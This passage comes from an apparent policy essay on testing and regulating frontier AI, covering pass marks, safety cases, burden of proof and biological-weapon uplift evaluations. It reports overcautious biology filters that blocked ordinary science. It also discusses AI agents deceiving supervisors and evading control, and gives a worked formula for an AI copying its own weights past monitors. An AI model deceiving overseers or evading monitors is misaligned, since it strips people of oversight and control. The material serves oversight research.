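These numbers are guesses, since nobody knows what an average deceptive model would cost the public or what share of frontier models are deceptive. A regulator can at least find out how much a wrong guess would matter. The table below uses the earlier test with four pass marks and shows the expected loss per 100 models when the regulator assumes one cost ratio and another is true. Each false fail counts as a loss of 1.

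| Ratio the regulator assumed | Loss if the true ratio is 1 | Loss if it is 10 | Loss if it is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 56 | 541 |
| 10 | 17 | 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 52 | 54 | 66 |

If the regulator thinks the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 100, the cautious choice is to set the mark for a ratio of 100, because the loss then never exceeds 66. An overly strict mark can produce a loss of at most 90, from failing every compliant model, whereas an overly lenient one can produce a loss several times larger. But if the true ratio is 1, this mark produces a loss of 52, five times the loss from passing every model without a test.

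The base rate of non-compliance affects the best pass mark in the same way as the cost ratio, because the formula multiplies the cost ratio by the odds of non-compliance and uses only the product. If a regulator believed that a tenth of applicants were non-compliant and then learns that half are, the best mark changes exactly as much as if a false pass turned out to be nine times as harmful as the regulator had thought. Disagreement about how many developers are non-compliant can therefore matter as much as disagreement about how bad a disaster would be.

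The regulator can estimate the base rate from its own results if it knows the test's error rates. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent, suppose that 87.5 percent of models pass. The share that comply is then

(0.875 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90

The same algebra corrects an expert's labels when her error rates are known. But with only 20 models, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, and frontier developers don't release many more models than that in a year or two.

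The costs are harder to estimate, but a regulator can work backwards from a pass mark to the costs that would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for the conventional drug trial standard, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug and a 90 percent chance of approving an effective one. They found that this standard would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 Americans. All 25 deadly diseases they studied were more severe than that.

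The same exercise works for the robots.txt test. Suppose that 90 percent of agents breach the rule in 0.1 percent of tasks and the rest do so in 0.5 percent. A limit of two breaches in 1,000 tasks is then the best choice only if passing one of the worse agents is between about 4 and 20 times as bad as failing one of the better ones. A limit of zero is best only if it is between about 100 and 500 times as bad. Few people could name the right ratio offhand, but website owners and developers could probably agree that ignoring a robots.txt file is not 100 times as bad as delaying a useful product, which would rule out the limit of zero.

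## What to do with a requirement that no test can settle

Take again the requirement that an AI agent must not deceive the people who supervise it, and suppose that no reliable test for it exists. The regulator has six options:

1. Delete the requirement.
2. Keep it, and refuse to approve any agent until somebody shows that the agent complies.
3. Set a future date for it, so that somebody has a reason to invent a test.
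4. Replace it with duties about how the developer builds and manages the agent.
5. Accept a safety case, which is a structured argument from several kinds of evidence.
6. Approve the agent only for restricted uses or under human supervision.

The first two match the two readings of Salvador's word "untenable". Elsewhere in *Certified Safe* he allows something like each of the other four, so he probably did not expect every requirement to have its own test.

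### Deleting the requirement or refusing approval

Deleting a requirement that no test can settle can be more honest than keeping it. Officials who enforce a requirement without a test may rely on a developer's reputation, and two similar agents may get different verdicts. A developer that looks hard for deception and reports what it finds is more likely to lose approval than one that barely looks. The public may also assume that approval means somebody checked. Deleting the requirement avoids these problems, as long as the regulator publishes a list of the hazards its approval does not cover.

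Deleting a requirement works best when the harms are modest and a court can remedy them afterwards. Salvador doubts that lawsuits could remedy the gravest harms from AI. A victim would struggle to prove negligence when nobody understands the models well, and the damages could bankrupt the company before it had paid them. The requirement not to deceive is also a bad candidate for deletion because an agent that deceives its testers can make its results on every other requirement worthless.

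Refusal makes most sense when the harm would be huge and a test is likely to arrive soon. Suppose an untested agent has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as 1,000 months of delay. It is then worth waiting up to 50 months for a test that would prevent the disaster. If the test is ten years away, the delay does more than twice as much harm as it prevents on average. Refusal also keeps honest agents off the market along with deceptive ones.

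### Forcing someone to invent the test

According to Salvador, one advantage of approval regulation is that developers would have a reason to invent better tests, since they would need them to get certified. American clean-air law is the usual precedent for this kind of pressure. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, although no carmaker had a production-ready device to do it. Lawyers call such rules technology-forcing. The carmakers won several postponements, and the full cuts took effect only in the early 1980s. But most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, which would hardly have happened so soon without the deadline.

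The carmakers only had to invent a device, though, because a test already existed. Officials could measure exhaust by running a car through a set driving cycle on rollers and analysing what came out of the tailpipe, so everyone could tell whether a new device worked. The majority in *Chrysler* made the same distinction between inventing a device and inventing its test.

There is not yet a reliable measure of deception. A developer waiting for approval benefits from any test its agent passes, reliable or not, so if regulators want developers to invent the test, they need their own way to judge it, such as a private set of models with and without planted deception. They also need to decide in advance what happens if no proposed test has done well enough by the deadline. Otherwise, the deadline will most likely be postponed again.

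### What aviation regulators accept besides tests

Aviation regulators accept several kinds of evidence besides experimental results. Guidance from the European Union's aviation agency lists ten ways for a manufacturer to show compliance, including design review, calculation, safety assessment, inspection and simulation as well as laboratory, ground and flight tests. This conflicts with the claim on which Salvador's standard rests, that each line of an aircraft's certification basis maps onto experimental results.

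One of Salvador's examples is the federal code's requirement for "an emergency means to enable a flight attendant to enter the pilot compartment" if the pilots become incapacitated. An inspector can check this by reading the drawings and opening the door, without an experiment in the ordinary sense. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is at the other extreme. Manufacturers show that they meet it mostly by analysis, combining the failure rates of individual parts.

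That analysis doesn't work for software, which has no parts that wear out, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can run a program long enough to measure such a low failure rate. Aviation regulators instead accept evidence about how the manufacturer developed the software. The main guide is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst result of a failure, from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. A manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Among other things, it must write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, have someone other than the author check the most important work, and control every later change.

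DO-178C does require tests. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level A, testers have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three cases: both conditions true, only the wheels on the ground, and only the lever pulled. Tests like these can show that the code meets its written requirements, but they don't measure how often it will fail in flight. DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any of its levels.

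Regulators approve the most critical software on an airplane without a test of known sensitivity and specificity, so the claim that every line maps onto experiments is false as it stands. The alternative is evidence about how the software was developed, but good evidence of this kind can show that a program matches its requirements even when the requirements are dangerous. Before two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the airplane's nose down as Boeing had specified, and the specification let the software rely on a single sensor.

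A defender of Salvador's standard could reply that "experiment" was just a careless word for any reliable check, and that a requirement belongs on the list if somebody can check it that way. For example, an inspector who opens a cockpit door will almost never be wrong about whether it opens. This version of the standard is more plausible than the original, but it still excludes the requirement about deception, because no inspector can tell whether an agent meets it by looking at the agent.

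The defender could add that DO-178C works only because engineers can read the software and trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. Decades of flying experience also show that software approved this way rarely fails. Nobody can trace an AI agent's behaviour in that way. This is a good reason not to copy DO-178C for AI models, but some other kind of evidence might be enough. A regulator has to look at the alternatives before concluding that a requirement with no reliable test is untenable.

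### Duties about how the developer manages risk

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, argue that most AI regulation should work through duties of this kind. They recommend management-based regulation, under which a company has to identify the risks of its own product, plan how to reduce them, carry out the plan, check the results and revise the plan. The regulator checks that the company does this but does not prescribe a design or a score.

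They mainly argue that AI products and their uses are too varied for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by zip code, and it could prevent developers from detecting that discrimination. They accept performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes, which can be given the same test as any other brakes. For a general-purpose model, the harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, too hard to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor. When harms are hidden or ill-defined, they write, management-based regulation may be "the only practical option".

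For the agent that might deceive its supervisors, a regulator could require the developer to write down how the agent might mislead people, to have testers try to provoke deception throughout training, and to record and report every case. An official can check whether the developer did each of these things. A developer that never looked for deception would be in breach even though nobody can tell whether its agent deceives.

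A company can do all this and still release a dangerous agent. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that companies may only "go through the motions" of planning, so they want regulators or other outsiders to audit them. They also cite evidence that such rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans.

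That evidence is weaker when applied to AI. Researchers could tell that the pollution and food rules worked because they could count pounds of chemicals and cases of illness. If nobody can measure how often agents deceive people, nobody can tell whether the plans are reducing deception, and an auditor can judge only whether a plan looks sensible. The evidence therefore best supports management-based regulation for hazards that can be measured at least after the fact, which are not the ones where regulators most need a substitute for tests.

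Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, try to reduce this problem by having outside assessors examine both the development process and its results. They consider each kind of evidence incomplete without the other. They tried their method on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing. They say they have not established that a better process causes better results, and that doing so would take long studies across many fields.

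The Great American AI Act, a US draft bill, would write a similar arrangement into law. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, developers would have to hire outside verifiers to audit them twice a year, and the verifiers would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities. The verifiers would also judge whether a developer's policies and practices were adequate to reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. They could easily check that a policy exists, but to judge whether it is adequate they would have to answer the same question that the missing test was supposed to answer.

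### How a safety case works

Salvador would let developers meet abstract requirements by argument, and the regulator would check both the argument and its evidence. He suggests writing the argument in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that engineers use for aircraft, submarines and railways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

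A safety case starts with a goal, divides it into sub-goals, and continues until each sub-goal is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give an example for an advanced AI system. One branch of it, slightly simplified, goes like this:

- **Goal:** The AI system will not cause a catastrophe.
  - **Sub-goal:** All copies of the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.
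    - **Sub-goal:** Outsiders will not steal the weights. *Evidence:* Independent auditors try to break into the servers and fail.
    - **Sub-goal:** The AI system will not copy its own weights elsewhere. *Evidence:* In a mock-up of the servers, monitors catch the system when it tries.

The full argument would need other branches for catastrophes that could happen while the weights stay where they are.

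The last piece of evidence lends itself to a calculation. Suppose that each time the system tries to copy its weights, it succeeds with probability *s*, the monitors catch it with probability *c*, and otherwise nothing happens and it can try again. If the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches an attempt, the chance that the system succeeds before that is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

If *s* is 1 percent and *c* is 19 percent, the chance is 5 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a system that fails without being noticed may learn something about the monitors. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting the system practise several times before anyone measures its success rate.

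*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has an even shorter chain of claims. Its broad claim is that the system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks, and one specific claim supporting it is that the system scored no higher than an apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. A tester can estimate the error rate of the specific claim. But the argument also depends on two assumptions that no score on those tasks can confirm: that the developer has thought of every important way the system could help an attacker, and that many small acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

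### Does a safety case have an error rate?

A regulator can estimate a test's error rates by trying it on models whose status is known, but a developer writes each safety case once, for one system. Nobody knows how often a persuasive case supports an unsafe system, but it has happened. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved.

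The problem may get worse as AI systems write more of the documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. That inference no longer holds when developers are in a hurry and an AI system can produce a coherent argument on request.

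One option is to estimate the probability that each claim is true and combine the estimates, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft. If an argument needs ten claims to hold, and each has a 99 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 90 percent chance. This calculation is useful for showing how small doubts accumulate, but the 99 percent figure is still a matter of opinion.

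Clymer and colleagues have a better reply, which is to test the people who judge the arguments. Researchers would train AI systems to behave in known ways and see whether auditors could predict that behavior. A regulator could extend this to whole safety cases by commissioning, say, 40 of them, half for systems with planted flaws, and counting how many of each kind its reviewers approved. The counts would give the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, as they would for a test. The exercise would be expensive, and, as with tests, its results would be reliable only if the planted flaws resembled natural ones.

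Barrett and colleagues would also examine the person who makes the final decision. That person would have to explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it, revise it, and list what they don't understand. They devised such examinations for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone. The examinations might well expose an official who had only skimmed the documents, but an official who understands an argument thoroughly can still be wrong.

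Another point in favour of safety cases is that ordinary test results also depend on untested arguments. Someone has to argue that the test measures the requirement and that the result will hold in use. A safety case puts those arguments in writing, where a critic can find the weak step. But it cannot supply missing evidence. If the only support for "the agent does not deceive its supervisors" is that testers have not caught it doing so, dividing that claim into smaller claims does not make it any stronger.

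### Restricted uses and human oversight

Salvador would let a developer avoid a troublesome requirement by narrowing the release. A restriction can sometimes also make the requirement easy to check. If nobody can show that an agent reliably obeys robots.txt, the developer could build a block into the browsing tool that stops it from opening any page the file disallows. The agent's own behavior then matters much less, and an inspector can read and test the block as ordinary software.

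This becomes harder as people want agents to do more. Clymer and colleagues think isolating an AI system, so that it has only a few ways to affect the world, is practical and could be a strong safeguard. But they point out that most intellectual work requires contact with the world, so an isolated system can do only part of it. A narrow setting can also be unsafe. Salvador thinks some of the most substantial risks come from models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders know so little about what those models do.

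Human oversight is the other common substitute. Stanovsky and colleagues, who object that AI benchmarks lack a causal theory, propose two tiers of rules. In high-risk uses, the AI system could not make decisions without a person's approval. In low-risk uses, the developer would have to define the ways the product can fail and tell users that nobody can fully prevent those failures.

A human overseer does not always prevent harm. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona one night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. A rule requiring a human overseer would not have helped, because the car already had one. Coglianese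 and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led it to test more at night.

Human overseers are best thought of as another safeguard whose error rates a regulator can measure. The regulator could slip 200 decisions that it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. If they approve 50, they miss about a quarter of such errors. The regulator should also check that they have enough time to review decisions carefully. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a careful check of each one takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 83 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

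Oversight is least convincing as a substitute for a test of deception, because the overseers are the people the agent would deceive. Testers could plant examples of deception to see whether overseers catch them, but this would cover only the deceptions the testers thought of. Overseers would do better to check the agent's reports against server logs and other records the agent cannot alter.

### Who loses when the evidence is missing

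Whichever substitute a regulator chooses, the evidence will sometimes be inconclusive. Whether the model is released then depends on who has to prove what. Under approval regulation, Salvador writes, the developer "must make a case for the safety of its product". If it can't, the model stays off the market.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 has the opposite rule. Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026),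 the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine the developers periodically. Developers could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of one of these kinds after finding it.

| Arrangement | Who has to show what | Result if nobody can show anything |
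|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | The developer shows that the model meets each requirement | The developer may not release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release the model |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Nobody, unless legislators lift the ban | The developer may not build the model |

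Suppose the evidence leaves a 20 percent chance that an agent would deceive its supervisors and evade their control, with catastrophic results. A developer seeking approval would probably fail, because an 80 percent chance of safety is not high confidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably fail to prove its case too. It would have to show that the catastrophe was imminent and, if the court applied the usual standard in American civil cases, more likely than not. Neely expects the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline figures.

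We can judge these rules with the earlier formula for the best pass mark. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, releasing the agent is better only if a wrongful release is less than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A standard of "more likely than not" makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. They could be for damage close to the billion-dollar threshold, since a long delay could cost a leading developer as much, but that is very hard to defend for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

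There is a serious reason to place the burden on the government. A regulator that can demand proof but has no test can block any model for as long as it likes. A judge at least makes the regulator give reasons. Salvador acknowledges that approval regulation has held back nuclear energy, though he says it may not be entirely to blame for the industry's decline. Placing the burden on the government also does less damage if developers remain liable for the harm they cause. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, on which it based the bill, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

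Critics thought the draft gave up too much. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework had asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as replying that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz answered that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. Anthropic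 has since promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Legislators could also divide the burden of proof. The government would first have to show a specific reason for concern, such as an agent misleading its evaluators in several trials. The developer would then have to explain why the agent was safe to release anyway. Neither side could win just because no conclusive test exists. The first step would need a low threshold, though, because a regulator with poor tests will often have only weak evidence.

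Proposals to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, take refusal further by stopping developers from building such a system at all, since testing a finished one might already be dangerous. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely, and strong public support for building it.

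A ban removes the need to test whether a superintelligent system is safe, but officials still have to decide which systems the ban covers. If the list of precursor traits is too broad, the law will prohibit ordinary products, which is the objection in the Reason article's title. If the list is too narrow, a developer can legally build most of a superintelligent system. Officials therefore need a reliable test for each trait on the list, preferably one that works before the developer finishes training the system.

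## One requirement taken through every step: help with biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set a capability threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company can release a model that reaches its threshold only after adding extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model at its "High" level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In a rulebook, the underlying requirement would be that a model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. This requirement is a hard case for Salvador's standard because the hazard is among the gravest and nobody can check a test by waiting for an attack.

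### How the companies word the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the threshold CB-1. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's version, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a third version.

| | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "significantly help" | Not stated | Weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
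| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift" | No generative AI | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Of the four parts of a testable requirement, these definitions supply the system and some of the conditions, but not the measurement or the limit. The commentary on OpenAI's framework objects that "High" could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Whether a test is possible depends on which is meant. If 77 novices worked with a model and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 4 percent, so no trial of that size could rule out 0.01 percent.

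A team mostly from Amazon has tried to fill the gaps in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a novice in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but has not finished a degree in the subject. The attack must be able to cause at least 100 casualties, and the model's help is compared with that of public tools such as a search engine. Help counts as material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

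This is much closer to something a tester could apply, but two of the choices are lenient. Anthropic's wording covers people with science degrees, while Amazon's study excludes anyone who has finished a biology degree, so the study could miss a model that mainly helps graduates. Requiring statistical significance also makes a model more likely to pass when the developer recruits fewer people, because a smaller study is less likely to detect real help.

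### Knowledge questions and expert probing

The cheapest tests are sets of questions for the model to answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, human experts average 22 percent. Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model had already outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the test by 2025. Anthropic's recent leading models all score far above the expert average, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. A routine software update to the test also reversed the order of two of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56 on the old version, but they scored 55 and 59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably treats such differences as meaningless.

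Another automated test measures whether a model can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

In expert probing, specialists work with the model on a scenario and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites. Experts also cannot easily judge how much the model would help a novice. Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model's suggestions caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

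### Trials with and without a model

A trial measures the help directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. The two main public trials in biology had very different results.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to finish | 0.24–2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63–6.87 |

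For the first, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with almost no laboratory experience to teach themselves five tasks, such as growing cells, that together stand in for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

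Only 4 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4 and 18.8 percent. Models still seemed to help somewhat. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

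The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded the trial and had an interest in the outcome. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

Zhang and colleagues gave their novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the participants were not using the models to their full potential. The design was looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, the other 47 worked under only one condition, and a few found some of the questions online.

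The second trial's interval starts almost exactly where the first one's ends. Both results can be right, because one trial measured finished laboratory work and the other measured correct answers. A developer and its critics could each cite one of them. For a requirement about making a weapon, the laboratory trial measures something closer to the hazard, but it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project.

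Gupta and colleagues tested written plans instead. One group of novices planned an attack using public tools, a second used a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material help only for radiological weapons. Each grade is an opinion about whether a plan would work, and nobody can check it by carrying out the plan.

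All of this evidence ages quickly. Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and some older ones.

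A trial result showing that a model materially helped novices stays useful for longer than one showing that it didn't, because a more capable successor without safeguards would probably help them too. If the old model didn't help, the successor still might. Anthropic alone released leading models in June, July, September and November 2026, so a regulator could not run an eight-week laboratory trial on each one without delaying most of them.

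### The error rates of a trial

Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of the knowledge tests or the expert ratings for this requirement. For the laboratory trial, the part of the error that comes from chance can be calculated once somebody sets the missing limit. Suppose a model breaks the requirement if it doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs, in which so few people finished, would have about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

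A regulator who failed a model only if the trial proved that it helped would therefore pass 64 percent of models that double the odds. The regulator could instead pass a model only if the trial rules out a doubling. Here is how the two rules compare for a trial of the same size, in which 6.6 percent of people without a model finish.

| Rule | Passes a model that doubles the odds | Passes a model that gives no help |
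|---|---|---|
| Pass unless the trial shows help | 64% | At least 95% |
| Pass only if the trial rules out a doubling | About 5% | About 30% |

The models of mid-2025 would have failed under the second rule, even though the people who used them did slightly worse than those who didn't. The two rows cover the same models and data, and differ only in the burden of proof.

A larger trial would make a harmless model more likely to pass the stricter rule. It would need about 840 people for such a model to pass 80 percent of the time. If the tasks were easy enough for 30 percent of unaided novices to finish, about 250 people would be enough, but the regulator would learn less about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

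### Known cases without a real attack

Those figures cover only errors due to chance. To learn whether a trial can recognise a dangerous model, a tester needs to try it on models known to help with biological weapons and models known not to. But direct evidence that a model helps would come from a catastrophe.

A third group of novices could do the same harmless laboratory tasks with an experienced biologist answering their questions, as a stand-in for the dangerous model. If this group finished far more often than the group with only the internet, the trial can detect expert-level help, and the absence of such a gain with a model would be some evidence that the model doesn't provide it. If the tutored group did no better, the tasks were too hard or the time too short, and the trial could not provide that evidence for any model. The laboratory trial had no tutored group, so its low completion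 rates are hard to interpret.

Clean cases are easier to find. A language model from before 2020 can serve as one, but it is so weak that telling it apart from a dangerous model proves little. A better one would be a recent model that its developer has retrained without material on viruses. A tester could compare it with the ordinary version and see whether knowledge tests, experts and trials all rank the two correctly.

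Neither substitute shows that success at harmless tasks predicts success with a weapon. Biosecurity specialists have to judge whether it does, whatever the study design. The laboratory trial also produced only one result for models from three companies taken together, so it counts as a single case for estimating how often such trials misjudge a model, no matter how many people take part.

### Deciding when the tests could not rule it out

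In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, under a standard it called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that they were necessary. Zhang and colleagues write that the decision was based partly on trials in which models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

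Other companies soon followed. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected successors to o3 to reach the "High" level. OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the rating as a precaution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards that year after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

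Anthropic has treated its leading models this way ever since. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. The card is inconsistent about its conclusion for Mythos 5.1. The summary says Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed results support only the view that it "may cross" the threshold.

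This hardly matters for Anthropic's own decision, since the safeguards apply either way. The company acknowledges that once the matching safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of its staff, but it leaves a regulator with less evidence about similar models from developers with weaker safeguards.

Despite its caution, Anthropic has still judged that some models fall short of some thresholds. In June 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited help. It has also repeatedly found that its best models fall short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It had revised the threshold's wording only the month before, to "better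 track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording may well be better, but a regulator could not rely on a limit that the developer can rewrite shortly before a close decision.

The finding for Mythos 5.2 in November was the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with it but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a limit set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell how close 15 days is to the threshold. Google acknowledges the same weakness, writing that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

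### The price of a low false-pass rate

At the CB-1 threshold, the companies have in effect chosen the second rule in the table. They treat a model as dangerous unless the tests show otherwise, which keeps false passes rare but makes false fails common. If the models of 2025 gave novices little practical help, as the laboratory trial suggests, some of them may have been false fails.

The formula for expected loss supports the choice, partly because failing the test has mild consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 1,000 times as bad as putting filters on a harmless one. The company should then add filters whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the company could only withhold the model, and withholding a harmless model did 50 times as much damage as filtering it, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 20. A regulator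 who used the companies' pass mark to ban models, rather than to require filters, would do much more damage whenever a harmless model failed.

Filters also get in the way of legitimate work, much of it by biologists. Anthropic sells its best model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent because too many harmless requests were setting them off. Anthropic kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters were stopping a great deal of ordinary science. A regulator would also need to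 know how many more dangerous requests now get through, which the 85 percent figure doesn't show.

### A narrower requirement

Both of those rates can be measured, so a requirement about the safeguards would be much easier to test than one about the model's effect on novices. With invented figures, it might read:

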